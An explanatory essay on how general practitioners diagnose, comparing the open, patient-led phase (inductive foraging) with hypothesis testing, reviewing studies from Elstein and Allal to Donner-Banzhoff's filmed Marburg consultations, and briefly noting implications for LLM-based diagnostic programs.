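# Two phases of diagnosis in primary care and their implications for automated diagnosis

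## What are the two phases, and why does primary care matter?

Diagnosis means finding out what explains a patient's complaint. In many health systems it starts in primary care, the part of the system people reach first, where general practitioners (GPs, called family physicians in North America) do this work. Writers on medical reasoning often divide the GP's diagnostic work into two phases. In the open phase, the GP searches broadly, without focusing the questions on any single disease. In the testing phase, the GP chooses questions, examinations and tests to confirm or reject particular diseases.

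The word "broad" makes this claim ambiguous, though it is hard to object to as stated. A doctor can search broadly by listening with no disease in mind, or by keeping a long list of diseases in mind from the first minute. Advice that suits one of these activities may be bad for the other.

### What a GP faces

A hospital specialist mostly sees patients whom another doctor has already examined and judged to belong in that specialty, whereas a GP's patients arrive unsorted. *The European Definition of General Practice / Family Medicine* (Allen, Gay and colleagues, 2023) is the official account of the discipline for WONCA Europe, the European organisation of family doctors. It begins with open access, meaning that the GP deals with all health problems, whatever the patient's age or sex. Much of the rest of the definition follows from that. Serious disease is less common than in hospital because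 no earlier selection has concentrated it. Patients tend to come when symptoms begin and the signs could fit many diseases. They often bring several complaints at once, and the doctor has to rank them.

There are thousands of diseases but far fewer symptoms, as the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) points out, so an early symptom such as fatigue is a poor guide to which disease a patient has. Many complaints never develop into a textbook disease. In *Approach to Diagnosis by Primary Care Clinicians and Specialists*, Rosser (1996) reported that family doctors see people with symptoms of anxiety in three or four of every 100 visits, but people who meet the formal criteria for an anxiety disorder in fewer than one visit in 1,000. Patients who don't meet the criteria may still be unwell enough to need help.

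According to Rosser, specialists draw their diagnostic ideas from a much shorter list of problems and usually have more time to confirm them. Rosser found only one trial that gave family physicians and hospital-style general internists the same simulated patients. The family physicians ordered fewer tests and made less precise diagnoses, but the outcomes were identical. One trial with simulated patients is limited evidence, but it suggests that a more precise diagnosis is not always worth the extra tests.

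Consultations are also short. Rosser put the average at 3.5 problems in a visit of 10 to 15 minutes. According to the Royal College of GPs' *GPs join NHS Forest alliance*, the median consultation in an international survey lasted 10 minutes in the UK and Germany and 15 to 25 minutes in the other countries. In the British computer records used in *Trends in clinical workload in UK primary care 2005–2019*, the average face-to-face GP consultation stayed slightly above eight minutes from 2011 onwards.

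A large share of these visits end without a named disease, though the size of that share depends a good deal on the coding system. Lehto, Kauppila and colleagues (2024), in *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care*, examined 503,001 GP visits in the Finnish city of Vantaa and found that doctors recorded only a symptom, such as abdominal pain or cough, in 13.5% of them. Rosendal, Carlsen and Rask (2016), in *Symptoms as the main problem*, asked 377 Danish GPs to register every patient on one working day. Among the 2,286 adults who had come about a health problem and later answered a questionnaire, 35% left with "symptoms only".

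Part of the gap comes from differences in classification. The Danish system, for instance, counts back pain as a symptom, while the Finnish one gives it a separate diagnostic category. Lehto and colleagues also think their figure is probably too low, since GPs mostly entered one label per visit and left nearly a tenth of visits without any code. The true share might therefore be anywhere from one visit in eight to one in three, and even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with a theory in which diagnosis ends when the doctor has identified the disease.

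The Danish GPs expected that no disease would ever emerge in just under half of the "symptoms only" patients, so the label doesn't always mean that a diagnosis is still to come. For the other patients, waiting is a way of investigating. Allen and colleagues describe how, once the GP has excluded anything immediately serious, the right decision may be to see how things develop and look again later. This is much easier for a GP who will see the same patient next month than for a specialist who has one appointment to reach an answer.

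### Some vocabulary

A diagnostic hypothesis is a disease or other explanation that the doctor is considering for a patient. The differential diagnosis is the current list of these hypotheses. It may shrink during the visit, but a new finding can also add to it.

A cue is any single piece of diagnostic information that the patient mentions or the doctor observes, and it can be an everyday detail. Donner-Banzhoff (2018), in *Solving the Diagnostic Challenge*, recalls a 63-year-old man with tiredness and low mood who mentioned that he had lately found it difficult to button his shirt, a hint of early Parkinson's disease. Another patient, a retired plumber with frequent bouts of coughing, mentioned that he regularly played the tuba in the local brass band. This was evidence against disease, and the doctor, who had been wondering about a breathing test, felt reassured about the man's lungs.

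The prior probability of a disease is how likely it is before the doctor learns a particular finding. It depends on which patients come in, so it differs between a GP's surgery and a hospital clinic even for the same complaint.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Rosser uses the example of a test for abnormal blood glucose that is positive in 400 of 500 affected people, a sensitivity of 80%, and negative in 450 of 500 unaffected people, a specificity of 90%. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are affected, 89% of positive results are correct. In a primary care population where one in ten is affected, only 47% are correct, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are the same. GPs and specialists can therefore disagree about the value of a test and both be right.

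### Two versions of the claim

The older version is the hypothetico-deductive model, which researchers drew from 1970s studies of doctors thinking aloud. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes the doctor generating one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter, then gathering further information to confirm or refute them. The model is still widely used. *Transforming clinical reasoning* restated it in January 2026 as a loop in which the doctor generates a hypothesis, orders or interprets a test, refines the hypothesis and starts again.

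People who hold this version don't agree on how long the list should be. The National Academies describe a "fairly broad list" that the doctor narrows to one or two candidates. The doctor then checks whether the leading diagnosis explains the signs and symptoms and fits what they know of the patient. Rosser, summarising the research of the 1970s, describes two or three working hypotheses, so few that the opening can hardly be called broad. In each account, the doctor forms hypotheses early, and these then guide almost everything the doctor asks.

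Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig (2014), in *Inductive foraging*, proposed that diagnosis in general practice includes a stage before the first hypothesis, which they say doctors and researchers have neglected. The doctor invites the patient to describe the problem, then lets the patient lead. The patient brings up whatever seems unusual or worrying, and the doctor at most encourages this with questions like "Have you noticed anything else?" The task is similar to noticing a dead pixel, which draws the eye while the rest of the screen goes unnoticed. The doctor is not trying to match the story to a known disease at this stage. Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig call this open search inductive foraging.

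In the 2018 article, Donner-Banzhoff added a middle step, the triggered routine. A symptom prompts the doctor to ask a standard set of questions about a problem area, without aiming at one disease. If a patient reports vomiting, for example, the doctor asks about abdominal pain and bowel movements. The doctor tests specific hypotheses only when the range of possible diagnoses is narrow enough and something important is still missing. By Donner-Banzhoff's reading of a study of real consultations, this happens in fewer than half of cases.

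The argument for holding back is that the problem space in general practice, meaning the whole range of symptoms, findings and explanations that could matter for a patient, is enormous. A doctor who starts with closed (yes-or-no) questions can explore only the parts of it that come to mind. A patient who is interrupted also tends to become passive and answer only what the doctor asks, leaving out unexpected details.

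The two versions conflict over the role of hypotheses in the first minutes. The hypothetico-deductive model holds that they make questioning efficient, while *Solving the Diagnostic Challenge* argues that they are irrelevant at that stage and often harmful. The two also differ on where errors occur. Premature closure means ending the search for information or explanations too early, and most writers have in mind a doctor who settles on one diagnosis before properly considering others. Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig add that it can also happen earlier, when the doctor stops listening and starts asking questions. A doctor could then weigh the alternatives carefully and still fail because they never heard the cue that mattered.

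It can be very hard for an observer to tell whether a doctor who is listening silently is already considering specific diseases. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (Willis, 2026) seems to describe listening and forming hypotheses as happening at once, with the GP hearing the patient's story while "a range of possible diagnoses begins to take shape". Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig themselves write of how far clinicians can hold back, which suggests that hypotheses occur to doctors whether or not they want them. The later sections rely on the distinction between letting patients talk and not yet thinking of diseases, because evidence that doctors let patients talk first does not show that they think of no diseases while listening. Nor does a long list of possible diseases replace giving the patient time to speak.

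The difference matters to builders of automated diagnosis, including those who use a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to generate text), because they too must decide what the program asks, when it narrows the possible diagnoses and when it stops. They are already making these decisions. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) has a program propose a small set of diseases and then ask questions to check them. *CDPR* (2026) instructs a program to start with basic laboratory tests and commit to a diagnosis once it has the key evidence. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system in a working primary care clinic.

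### A woman with three months of tiredness

Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig illustrate their proposal with a 52-year-old woman who has been tired for three months. A vast number of diseases can cause tiredness, but each definite physical cause is rare. Psychological disorders are more common, and often the doctor finds no specific cause.

Suppose the doctor goes straight to questions and routine checks, which in the example cover the woman's vital signs (such as pulse and temperature), the criteria for depression, and any medication that can cause tiredness. These are sensible checks, but all come back negative. They make a few explanations less likely and give the doctor no particular reason to look anywhere else.

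Given enough time, though, she mentions without prompting that she had pain in the front of her neck and a flu-like illness six months ago. None of the routine questions covered this, because it was in the past and involved a part of the body with no obvious link to tiredness. It would probably not have been in her notes either, since she had not sought medical help for it.

Here the open phase gives way to the testing phase. The thyroid gland sits at the front of the neck, so the unusual combination of neck pain and a flu-like illness leads the doctor to suspect thyroiditis, an inflammation of that gland. Thyroiditis can leave the thyroid underactive, which causes tiredness. The doctor now has a specific hypothesis to investigate, and later findings supported it.

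Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig conclude that an early switch to question and answer would have made the process longer and delayed the diagnosis considerably. That may be right, but this is a single case they chose to illustrate their idea, and there was no consultation with an early switch to compare it with. An underactive thyroid is also a familiar cause of tiredness, so a doctor working from a longer list of hypotheses could well have included it from the start and ordered the blood test without hearing about the neck pain. The case is therefore evidence against using a short list of closed questions, but much weaker evidence against using a long list of hypotheses.

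By contrast, one of the cases in Willis depends on a question from the doctor. A 42-year-old non-smoker has had a dry cough for six months, and the doctor has learned little from a chest X-ray, blood tests and trials of treatment. She says that the cough gets worse after exercise and in cold air only when the doctor asks specifically whether it varies, because she had never made the connection. A breathing test then confirms asthma. This too is a teaching case, and it is arguable which version it favours, since a doctor might ask about variation with asthma already in mind or might ask anyone who coughs. But this doctor did have to ask, because patients can lead a doctor only to things they have noticed as out of the ordinary.

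## How early do doctors form diagnostic hypotheses?

Standard textbooks around 1970 told doctors to collect the facts first. In Harvey and Bordley's *Differential Diagnosis*, for example, the doctor takes a history, examines the patient and orders tests, and only then lists the diseases that might explain the findings. Allal's *Training of Medical Students in a Problem-Solving Skill* (1973) calls this the "reserve judgment" approach and reports that experienced doctors didn't follow it, although they had trained in it. Nearly all of them formed a hypothesis within minutes and gathered the rest of their information with it in mind.

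Allal worked on a research project at Michigan State University whose results are a main source of the hypothetico-deductive model. The project's directors, Arthur Elstein and Lee Shulman, published the work with Sarah Sprafka as *Medical Problem Solving* (1978).

### What the founding studies measured

Earlier researchers had given doctors card-sorting tasks or a medical version of Twenty Questions. Elstein's group wanted a task closer to real practice, so they used standardised patients, actors trained to present a fixed case. Specialists in internal medicine saw these actors as they would see a new patient, and thought aloud. Afterwards they reviewed a recording of the encounter and reported what they had been thinking, a technique called stimulated recall.

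Allal analysed three of the cases. Within five minutes, 95% of doctors had formed a hypothesis in one case, 82% in another and 100% in the third. The average number of hypotheses per doctor ranged from 4.2 to 7.0. At McMaster University in Canada, Barrows and Bennett were doing similar work with neurologists, who held between three and five hypotheses. They wrote that hypotheses "pop" into the doctor's head almost before the interview begins.

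Five minutes is early in a full work-up with an examination and tests, but it would be more than half of the eight-minute consultation typical of British general practice. The Michigan doctors also asked an average of about 7, 14 and 21 questions in the three cases before they reported a first hypothesis. Some probably had an idea before they put it into words, so the true numbers may be lower. But if the reported numbers are accurate, doctors in the case that averaged 21 questions did a fair amount of searching with no disease in mind.

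Allal also defines "hypothesis" broadly. The definition includes vague labels such as "psychological problem" and "organic disorder" as well as precise ones such as "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack), and a doctor could hold both kinds at once. A doctor who thinks after two minutes that the problem is probably psychological has a hypothesis by this definition, but is not yet choosing questions with a single disease in mind.

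Allal gives several reasons why doctors would work this way. Unlike someone solving a logic puzzle, a doctor isn't told what to prove, and the patient may have one disease, several related ones or several unrelated ones. A few hypotheses give the doctor something definite to aim at. They also provide a rough rule for when to stop investigating, because the doctor can treat the disease that the findings support once the others look unlikely. Hypotheses also help with memory, because people can hold only about seven separate items in mind for a short time, and a doctor who files each finding under a hypothesis has fewer items to hold.

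For the point about memory, Allal cites two early studies, which found that doctors failed to recall information unrelated to any hypothesis they were considering. A doctor could forget the tired woman's remark about her neck pain in this way.

Allal knew about the danger of premature closure and suggested two protections against it. One is to hold several competing hypotheses. The other, which came from Elstein's group, is to keep asking some routine questions, because these can turn up facts that the doctor's hypotheses would never have led to. So the model's founders didn't think doctors should base every question on a hypothesis. Their routine questions served part of the purpose that Donner-Banzhoff later assigned to triggered routines.

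### The same pattern in general practice

The Michigan doctors were hospital-style specialists. In *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice* (1982), Barrows, Norman and colleagues wanted to know what an average practising doctor does. They randomly chose 18 family physicians and 19 general internists and sent simulated patients, each with one of four problems, to their usual practice settings. They observed 62 encounters, and each doctor then reviewed the video and transcript.

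The doctors consistently formed several hypotheses early and chose questions to decide between them, rather than running through a routine inquiry to build up a full set of facts. This approach varied little from one problem to another, and doctors who formed accurate hypotheses promptly tended to reach more accurate diagnoses.

This is good support for the model, since the doctors were a random sample and half of them worked in family medicine. However, it is not fully independent of Shulman and Elstein's work. Barrows and Tamblyn (1980) report that Barrows worked briefly with Shulman and Elstein in 1969, when both groups were planning to use simulated patients, and the two groups used similar methods to elicit doctors' thoughts.

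Researchers have found conflicting results on whether family physicians and internists form the same number of hypotheses. *Comparison of diagnostic methods* (1980) describes an earlier Canadian study with four simulated patients in which the two groups formed the same number and type of hypotheses, though the family physicians asked fewer questions and examined less. In *The diagnostic process in primary care* (1987), internists formed more hypotheses than family physicians, formed more specific ones, and arrived sooner at those related to the final diagnosis. If the later result is right, family physicians are somewhat slower to name particular diseases, as one would expect of doctors who see unsorted patients.

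*The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (Gruppen and colleagues, 1988) examined doctors' hypotheses in 119 primary care encounters. In 78% of them, the doctor came up with the "correct" hypothesis from the chief complaint alone (the problem the patient first named), and in another 16% from the history. The physical examination and rapid laboratory tests hardly ever produced the correct hypothesis, but they did more to eliminate the alternatives.

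A doctor who thinks of five possible causes for a patient's cough will often have the right one among them, but still has to find out which it is. A single best guess is less likely to be right. In *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, GPs guessed the cause of chest pain after the first minutes of the visit, and 51% of the guesses matched the diagnosis that stood a year later, rising to 65% for severe illness. The rest of the investigation raised the share of appropriate diagnoses to over 80%.

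Doctors often think of the right explanation very early, but at least with chest pain, they would be wrong about half the time if the visit ended there.

### When the first thought leaves out cancer

An early hypothesis might be harmless if doctors drop it easily. In *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues looked at whether first thoughts persist. Ninety British GPs worked through six cases online, while a researcher on the phone displayed the answer to each question they asked. In three cases, cancer was possible but not obvious. The other three (gout, asthma and a feverish child) were decoys to keep the GPs from guessing the subject of the study.

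The other three patients were over 60. One had been constipated for a month, one had been coughing for six weeks and one had been suffering from back pain for more than two months. Each had an existing condition that could account for the symptom, such as irritable bowel syndrome in the patient with constipation. None had an alarm symptom such as rectal bleeding or coughing up blood. Unless the GP had already referred them, the patients came back some weeks later, no better and with new complaints.

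The GPs thought aloud in two of the three cancer cases. Two raters noted whether each GP mentioned cancer after reading the opening description and before asking for anything more. Cancer was among the final diagnoses in 62% of consultations where the GP had mentioned it at that point (67 of 108), compared with 25% where the GP had not (26 of 104). Early mention of cancer was associated with odds of a cancer diagnosis about five times as high and odds of an appropriate referral about twice as high.

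GPs who mentioned cancer at the start went on to ask more questions relevant to cancer, and the researchers estimated that this explained 29% of the association. The rest could come from how GPs interpreted the answers, or from differences between the GPs themselves, since a doctor who is generally wary of cancer will tend both to mention it early and to record it at the end. The study didn't assign first impressions at random, so it can't separate these explanations.

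The raters couldn't classify another 85 openings, because the GP talked about what to ask and which tests to order without saying what disease these were for. Kostopoulou and colleagues left these out of the main comparison. The GPs diagnosed cancer in 51 of the 85 consultations (60%), almost the same rate as the GPs who had named it at once. Many of them may have been thinking of cancer without saying so. But the doctors who did badly seem to be those who began with other explanations and left cancer out, not those who began without naming any disease. Counting the 85 as "cancer not mentioned" roughly halves the odds ratio, from 4.9 to 2.4.

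GPs made appropriate referrals in 33% of first consultations and 57% of return visits, but the share with a cancer diagnosis rose only from 49% to 53%. Many GPs seem to have referred patients because they hadn't improved, without changing their minds about the likely disease.

Kostopoulou and colleagues mention a possible reason why cancer was missing from so many first thoughts. In earlier research with short written cases, family physicians thought of common diagnoses first and rarer, more serious ones later. That order makes sense when most coughs are harmless, but a doctor who stops after two or three ideas will tend to leave out the dangerous ones.

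Danish data on real cancer patients show a similar pattern. In *Alignment between the patient's cancer worry and the GP's cancer suspicion*, the patient, the GP or both had not considered cancer or another serious disease at the first visit in six out of ten cases. A long wait before referral was most likely when the patient wasn't worried about cancer and the GP didn't suspect anything serious. Vague symptoms would make both the lack of suspicion and the long wait more likely, so the lack of suspicion may not have caused the delay. Kostopoulou and colleagues nevertheless concluded that doctors should get help while they are still forming hypotheses, and trials of early support have tested this idea.

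### Does the timing matter?

If diagnosis works because of early hypotheses, people who form them early should do better than people who wait. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, tested this with 30 medical students about to begin their fourth year. Each student solved three written cases, choosing which information to uncover. Sprafka told one group to form hypotheses early, told another to withhold judgment until they had all the information, and gave a third neither instruction. Some students in each group had to think aloud.

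The instructions about hypotheses had no overall effect on how thorough, efficient or accurate the students were. Sprafka then regrouped the students by when they had actually formed their first hypothesis and by how many hypotheses they had considered, and again found little difference.

This result counts against the strong version of the hypothetico-deductive model, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. With only thirty students spread over six combinations of instructions, the study could easily have missed a real effect. "Late" also meant only that the student had asked at least one question before forming a hypothesis. By that standard the Michigan doctors, who on average asked between 7 and 21, were late as well. Sprafka's regrouping compares students who formed a hypothesis instantly with students who may have formed one a moment later, so it is little evidence about the value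 of a long open phase.

The content of the hypotheses separated good performance from bad. On one case, students with low scores either never thought of the right answer or dropped it, and they produced a wider variety of wrong answers. On another, where the solution had several parts, the low scorers thought of the parts but then dropped them.

Sprafka also describes an experiment in which Elstein and colleagues gave four written cases to 15 doctors. In one case, the doctors who thought of the right hypothesis early needed less information to solve it. Another case began by suggesting an attractive but wrong diagnosis. All the doctors who solved it thought of the right answer late, and those who failed had restricted their search. Since an early hypothesis can help or hinder depending on whether it is right, an average over many cases could easily show no effect of timing.

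Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reviewed thirty years of such work and found little evidence of a general reasoning skill separate from knowledge. Experts and novices went through much the same process. Experts didn't form more hypotheses than novices or form them sooner, but their hypotheses were better. Success on one case was also only weakly correlated with success on the next, typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A doctor with a better method should do well on all kinds of cases, so these low correlations suggest that performance depends on how much the doctor knows about the particular problem.

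In *Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) tested students from three classes with a simulated patient and followed 22 students year by year into their first year after graduation. Most measures of the reasoning process were unrelated to the students' level of training. Only a score for the content of their hypotheses both rose with training and was associated with better results.

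Allal's own experiment fits this quite well. It involved 48 second-year medical students. Those she trained watched films of the first minutes of a consultation, then compared their hypotheses with those of experienced doctors. The training improved the students' hypotheses. Some also saw films in which the doctors' thoughts were audible, to teach them how the experts had reached their hypotheses, but they did no better than the others.

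The hypothetico-deductive model may therefore correctly describe how doctors diagnose but be a poor guide to diagnosing well, since unsuccessful diagnosticians also form and test hypotheses.

### Recognition from experience

Allal showed eight experienced doctors films of the openings of eight patient encounters and concluded that the doctors' diagnostic hypotheses came mostly by direct association rather than deliberate search. Later researchers developed this into the theory that a doctor recognises a new case by its resemblance to earlier ones, much as people recognise a dog without going through a list of features.

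One experiment in Norman's review shows how automatic this can be. Junior doctors learned to read electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Half saw a tracing of a certain kind of heart attack and were told it came from a 55-year-old banker. The other half saw the same condition but were told the patient was an 80-year-old woman. Later they all saw a tracing from a 55-year-old banker with a different heart problem. Those who had seen the earlier banker's tracing diagnosed this one correctly 23% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The banker's age and job had no bearing on the diagnosis, and the doctors presumably didn't know they were using them.

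Context often helps doctors form hypotheses. In *Contextual factors in the activation of first diagnostic hypotheses* (1987), experts produced almost 50% more correct hypotheses than novices and remembered more of the contextual information, especially the parts relevant to the patient's problem.

Elstein himself limited the original model to account for recognition. In *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, Elstein and Schwarz (2002) write that experts often do no explicit hypothesis testing in familiar situations and probably reserve it for difficult cases. Difficulty depends on the doctor's knowledge and experience as much as on the patient, so one GP may recognise a rash at a glance while another needs to ask ten questions.

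In some visits, the doctor must know the answer as soon as the patient names a complaint, so there are no separate phases. But Gruppen's figures still show that the complaint and the history supply the hypotheses, while the examination and tests help to eliminate the wrong ones. The figures are evidence against the idea that doctors need a long search to come up with the right hypothesis. They don't settle whether the doctor should let the patient go on talking after forming a hypothesis, but the chest pain study, where half the first guesses were wrong, is a reason to think so.

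Experiments on combining the two kinds of thinking give some support to starting with a hunch. In one that Norman describes, medical students learned to diagnose skin conditions, and those who went by overall resemblance were as accurate as those who carefully listed features. In a later study, a group that began with resemblance and then checked systematically was about 10% more accurate. In another experiment, students reading electrocardiograms did best when they first looked for evidence of a possible diagnosis and then reasoned from the evidence to a diagnosis.

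These results favour forming a hypothesis first and searching broadly second, the reverse of the order that Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig recommend. It is doubtful how far they apply to a conversation, because a tracing or photograph shows all its information at once, however the student reads it, whereas a patient who is asked closed questions early may leave things out.

### Actors always have something to find

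Most of the evidence for early hypotheses comes from studies using actors and written cases, and these settings may partly produce the behaviour they are meant to reveal. Barrows and Tamblyn describe the simulated patient as a "standardized problem". Somebody has written the case around an answer, and a doctor taking part in research on reasoning will assume that there is one. In the Danish survey of ordinary visits, a third of adults left with a symptom but no diagnosed disease. A doctor who expects a case to have an answer has more reason to start guessing diseases than one who expects that there will often be no disease to find.

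Another weakness of written cases is that many supply all the findings together, which Nendaz and colleagues point out leaves out the work of deciding what to ask. The rules of an interactive task can also shape the reasoning. In the Twenty Questions study, neurologists appeared to move steadily from general questions to specific ones. Sprafka thinks this was very likely an artefact, because the neurologists could ask only yes-or-no questions and the efficient strategy was to halve the possibilities each time.

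Thinking aloud may also prompt hypotheses that doctors wouldn't otherwise form. Critics at the time worried that it makes thought more orderly, and in Sprafka's experiment the students who had to talk formed significantly more hypotheses on one of the three cases. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that it lengthened consultations from about seven minutes to eight but didn't alter diagnoses or referrals. We can't tell from this whether the GPs would have thought of as many diseases if they had worked silently.

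These objections don't refute the model. The encounters Gruppen studied took place in primary care, the chest pain patients were real, and doctors in both studies produced reasonable hypotheses very early. But a GP who can give a diagnosis after two minutes when a researcher asks for one might not be using it to choose the next question in an ordinary consultation.

A quick judgment can also influence a visit without naming a disease. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, GPs reported a gut feeling in almost every consultation about a new problem, and about three-quarters of these feelings were of reassurance. When the GP had a sense of alarm, the patient's chance of being diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months was 12.3%, compared with 4.6% overall, and the GP ordered more tests and made more referrals. This early sense of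 alarm is apparently useful, but it is not yet a hypothesis that a doctor could test.

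## What do GPs do in real consultations?

A GP who feels alarmed before suspecting any particular disease has noticed that something isn't normal. Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig call this "pattern failure", as opposed to the pattern recognition that lets a doctor name a familiar rash, and put it at the centre of inductive foraging. One of their examples comes from interviews with Welsh GPs who had seen children with meningococcal disease, an infection so rare that hardly any GP can learn to recognise it from experience. Some of these GPs had reacted to a child who was crying oddly or wouldn't interact with anyone. In one case the clue was that the mother, who had three children and usually coped well, burst into tears. The GPs couldn't yet match what they saw to a disease, but they rightly sent the children straight to hospital.

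These GPs were looking back on cases that had turned out to be serious, so the interviews don't show how often the same unease turns out to be unfounded. They do help explain why the theory lets the patient lead. To notice that something is abnormal, a doctor has to compare it with what is normal for this patient or for similar people, and patients know their own normal state much better than the doctor does. Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig point out that the pain a woman with rheumatoid arthritis has on a good day could be devastating to someone who has never had joint trouble. They quote a Swiss GP who compared the patient to "a sniffer dog on a leash", leading the doctor to places where there is something to find.

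GPs also have a psychological reason for keeping hypotheses out of the opening of a consultation. Once a doctor has a first hypothesis, whatever the patient says next either bears on it or seems irrelevant. The doctor can then discard much of what the patient says, which simplifies the problem, perhaps too early.

Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig had only indirect evidence for their theory when they proposed it, and they noted that few researchers had studied diagnosis in real practice. Donner-Banzhoff then led a study of diagnosis in real consultations.

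### Twelve GPs on film

For *The Phenomenology of the Diagnostic Process*, Donner-Banzhoff, Seidel and colleagues (2017) asked 12 full-time GPs in the district around Marburg, Germany, to let them film three half-day sessions each. All 12 agreed. The GPs had a median of 21 years in primary care, and all had taught students or trainees. The researchers included visits for any complaint and left out only those planned for another purpose, such as monitoring a chronic disease. They filmed 282 consultations and analysed 134, after setting aside poor recordings and visits with no diagnostic content.

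After each patient, the GP gave a recorded interview, usually six or seven minutes long, about their first impression, what they already knew about the patient and which hypotheses they had considered. Two physicians then coded the transcripts. In a trial on three consultations and three interviews, two raters working independently agreed 84% of the time.

The unit of analysis was the diagnostic episode, in which a patient brings up a new complaint and the GP gathers information about it. The 134 consultations contained 163 episodes, and the coders looked for four ways of getting information in each.

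Inductive foraging ended when the patient paused or suggested a diagnosis, or when the GP interrupted. In the paper's example, a patient said he stopped breathing at night and that, according to his wife, it took 30 seconds and a kick before he started again.

Descriptive questions are closed questions about a symptom that the patient has already mentioned, such as "where, exactly, do you feel the pain?"

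In one triggered routine, a patient who complained of diarrhoea had to answer questions about blood in the stool, nausea, vomiting and temperature.

In hypothesis testing, the GP asks questions about a specific disease. For example, the GP who had heard about the pauses in breathing asked whether the patient snored and how he felt in the morning, then told him that he might have sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

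The researchers also counted cues in a smaller random sample of five consultations from each practice, except one that had only three. This adds up to 58 consultations, but the results table has 68. If a detail, such as what brought the pain on, changed the meaning of an earlier cue, they counted it as a separate cue. They listed the physical examination separately because it produced many cues, although they didn't regard it as a way of thinking.

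| Source of information | Who leads | Episodes in which it occurred (of 163) | Average share of cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive foraging | Patient | 128 (79%) | 31% |
| Descriptive questions | GP | 137 (84%) | 25% |
| Triggered routines | GP | 62 (38%) | 12% |
| Hypothesis testing | GP | 63 (39%) | 12% |
| Physical examination | GP | 138 (85%) | 20% |

The percentages in the middle column are shares of episodes, but the paper's abstract describes several of them as shares of consultations. The difference matters for inductive foraging, which occurred in 91% of consultations but 79% of episodes. The 91% is probably a slight underestimate, because five of the 12 consultations without an open phase were missing their beginning for technical reasons.

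The open phase lasted a median of 34 seconds, ranging from six seconds to just under three minutes, in consultations that averaged ten minutes. The GPs encouraged patients mainly by paraphrasing what they had said, giving short verbal prompts and using nonverbal signals. But in 57% of the consultations with an open phase, the GP ended it by interrupting, usually with a closed question.

Even so, patients conveyed a lot in that time. The open phase took about 15% of a typical episode but supplied 31% of the cues, so patients gave cues at roughly twice the average rate. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median for all the recordings and the other is an average for the smaller sample. Some of these cues were also unavoidable, because patients have to say why they came.

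Hypothesis testing supplied only 12% of the cues, and Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues conclude that it plays a smaller role than researchers had thought. They attribute this to the mental effort of judging each new cue against several hypotheses, which may be more than anyone can manage during a conversation.

The 12% average includes episodes with no hypothesis testing. If the smaller sample was typical of the whole, testing supplied about three in ten cues in the episodes where GPs used it, so they seem to have relied on it quite heavily in those episodes.

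### How far to trust the 12%

The coding is weakest at the boundary between a triggered routine and a hypothesis test, which Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues admit was sometimes hard to draw. For example, a GP might ask a patient with diarrhoea about blood in the stool and a high temperature because they suspect a bacterial infection of the gut or an inflammatory bowel disease, or because they ask everybody with diarrhoea these questions.

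The definitions make such cases more likely to be classed as triggered routines. They even count formal clinical prediction rules as triggered routines, although a rule for estimating the risk of a blood clot in the leg, for example, is about one disease.

The coders also couldn't observe unspoken hypotheses. They marked a passage as hypothesis testing if the GP named the hypothesis in the interview or if the questions clearly related to a specific disease. The researchers chose not to question GPs closely about whether they had a hypothesis at a particular moment, because they thought this would interfere with the GPs' reasoning. This was sensible if they wanted natural consultations, but it means the recordings can't show that GPs listened without a disease in mind.

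In the sleep apnoea case, the patient's description counts as inductive foraging. But the GP's next question was whether he snored, so the GP had almost certainly thought of sleep apnoea while the patient was still talking.

Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues accept that doctors may think of diseases during the open phase. They claim only that doctors don't need these hypotheses to gather information at that point and should hold off acting on them. The recordings fit this claim much better than the stronger claim that doctors have no disease in mind during the open phase.

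If GPs had an unstated hypothesis behind every question and examination, 69% of the cues would count as guided by a hypothesis (the sum of the last four rows of the table). If only the passages coded as hypothesis testing were guided by one, the figure would be 12%. The true figure must lie between these two, and the study can't narrow it down much. Patients volunteered the remaining 31% of cues without being asked a specific question, so that share doesn't depend on what the GP was thinking.

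Counting cues also treats them all as equally useful. A patient might mention four trivial things in the first half-minute, then reveal the fact that settles the diagnosis in reply to a direct question. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues suspect that cues from routines and hypothesis tests mattered more than those from the open phase. They didn't measure the cues' relevance or compare accurate diagnoses with inaccurate ones, so the study describes what experienced GPs do but doesn't show that it works.

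On the other hand, everyday consultations may contain even less hypothesis testing than the recordings. The GPs knew they would be interviewed about their reasoning afterwards, and some seem to have pursued more hypotheses and collected more information than usual.

Despite the large number of consultations, there are two more reasons to be cautious about the results. The theory of inductive foraging came before the study, and Donner-Banzhoff helped to create the theory, design the study and supervise the coding. Somebody with a different theory might have divided the same conversations differently. The threshold for an open phase was also low, since six seconds of undirected talk could qualify. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues answer that patients usually revealed much more in the open phase than the complaint itself, which is plausible given the number of cues. But the results don't show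 that nine out of ten GPs let patients talk freely at length.

The 12 GPs were also a convenience sample. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues think primary care physicians in general are unlikely to think very differently, but what doctors do certainly varies between health systems. The Marburg GPs physically examined the patient in 89% of consultations. *Work Content of General Practitioners in Beijing, China* reports a physical examination in 15.5% of 1,100 observed consultations and any history taking in 64%. When the doctor took a history, it lasted just over a minute on average. The Beijing figures cover visits of all kinds, including many that probably involved no new complaint, so a direct comparison would exaggerate the difference. They are still a good reason not to assume that the Marburg percentages apply everywhere.

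### What GPs report about themselves

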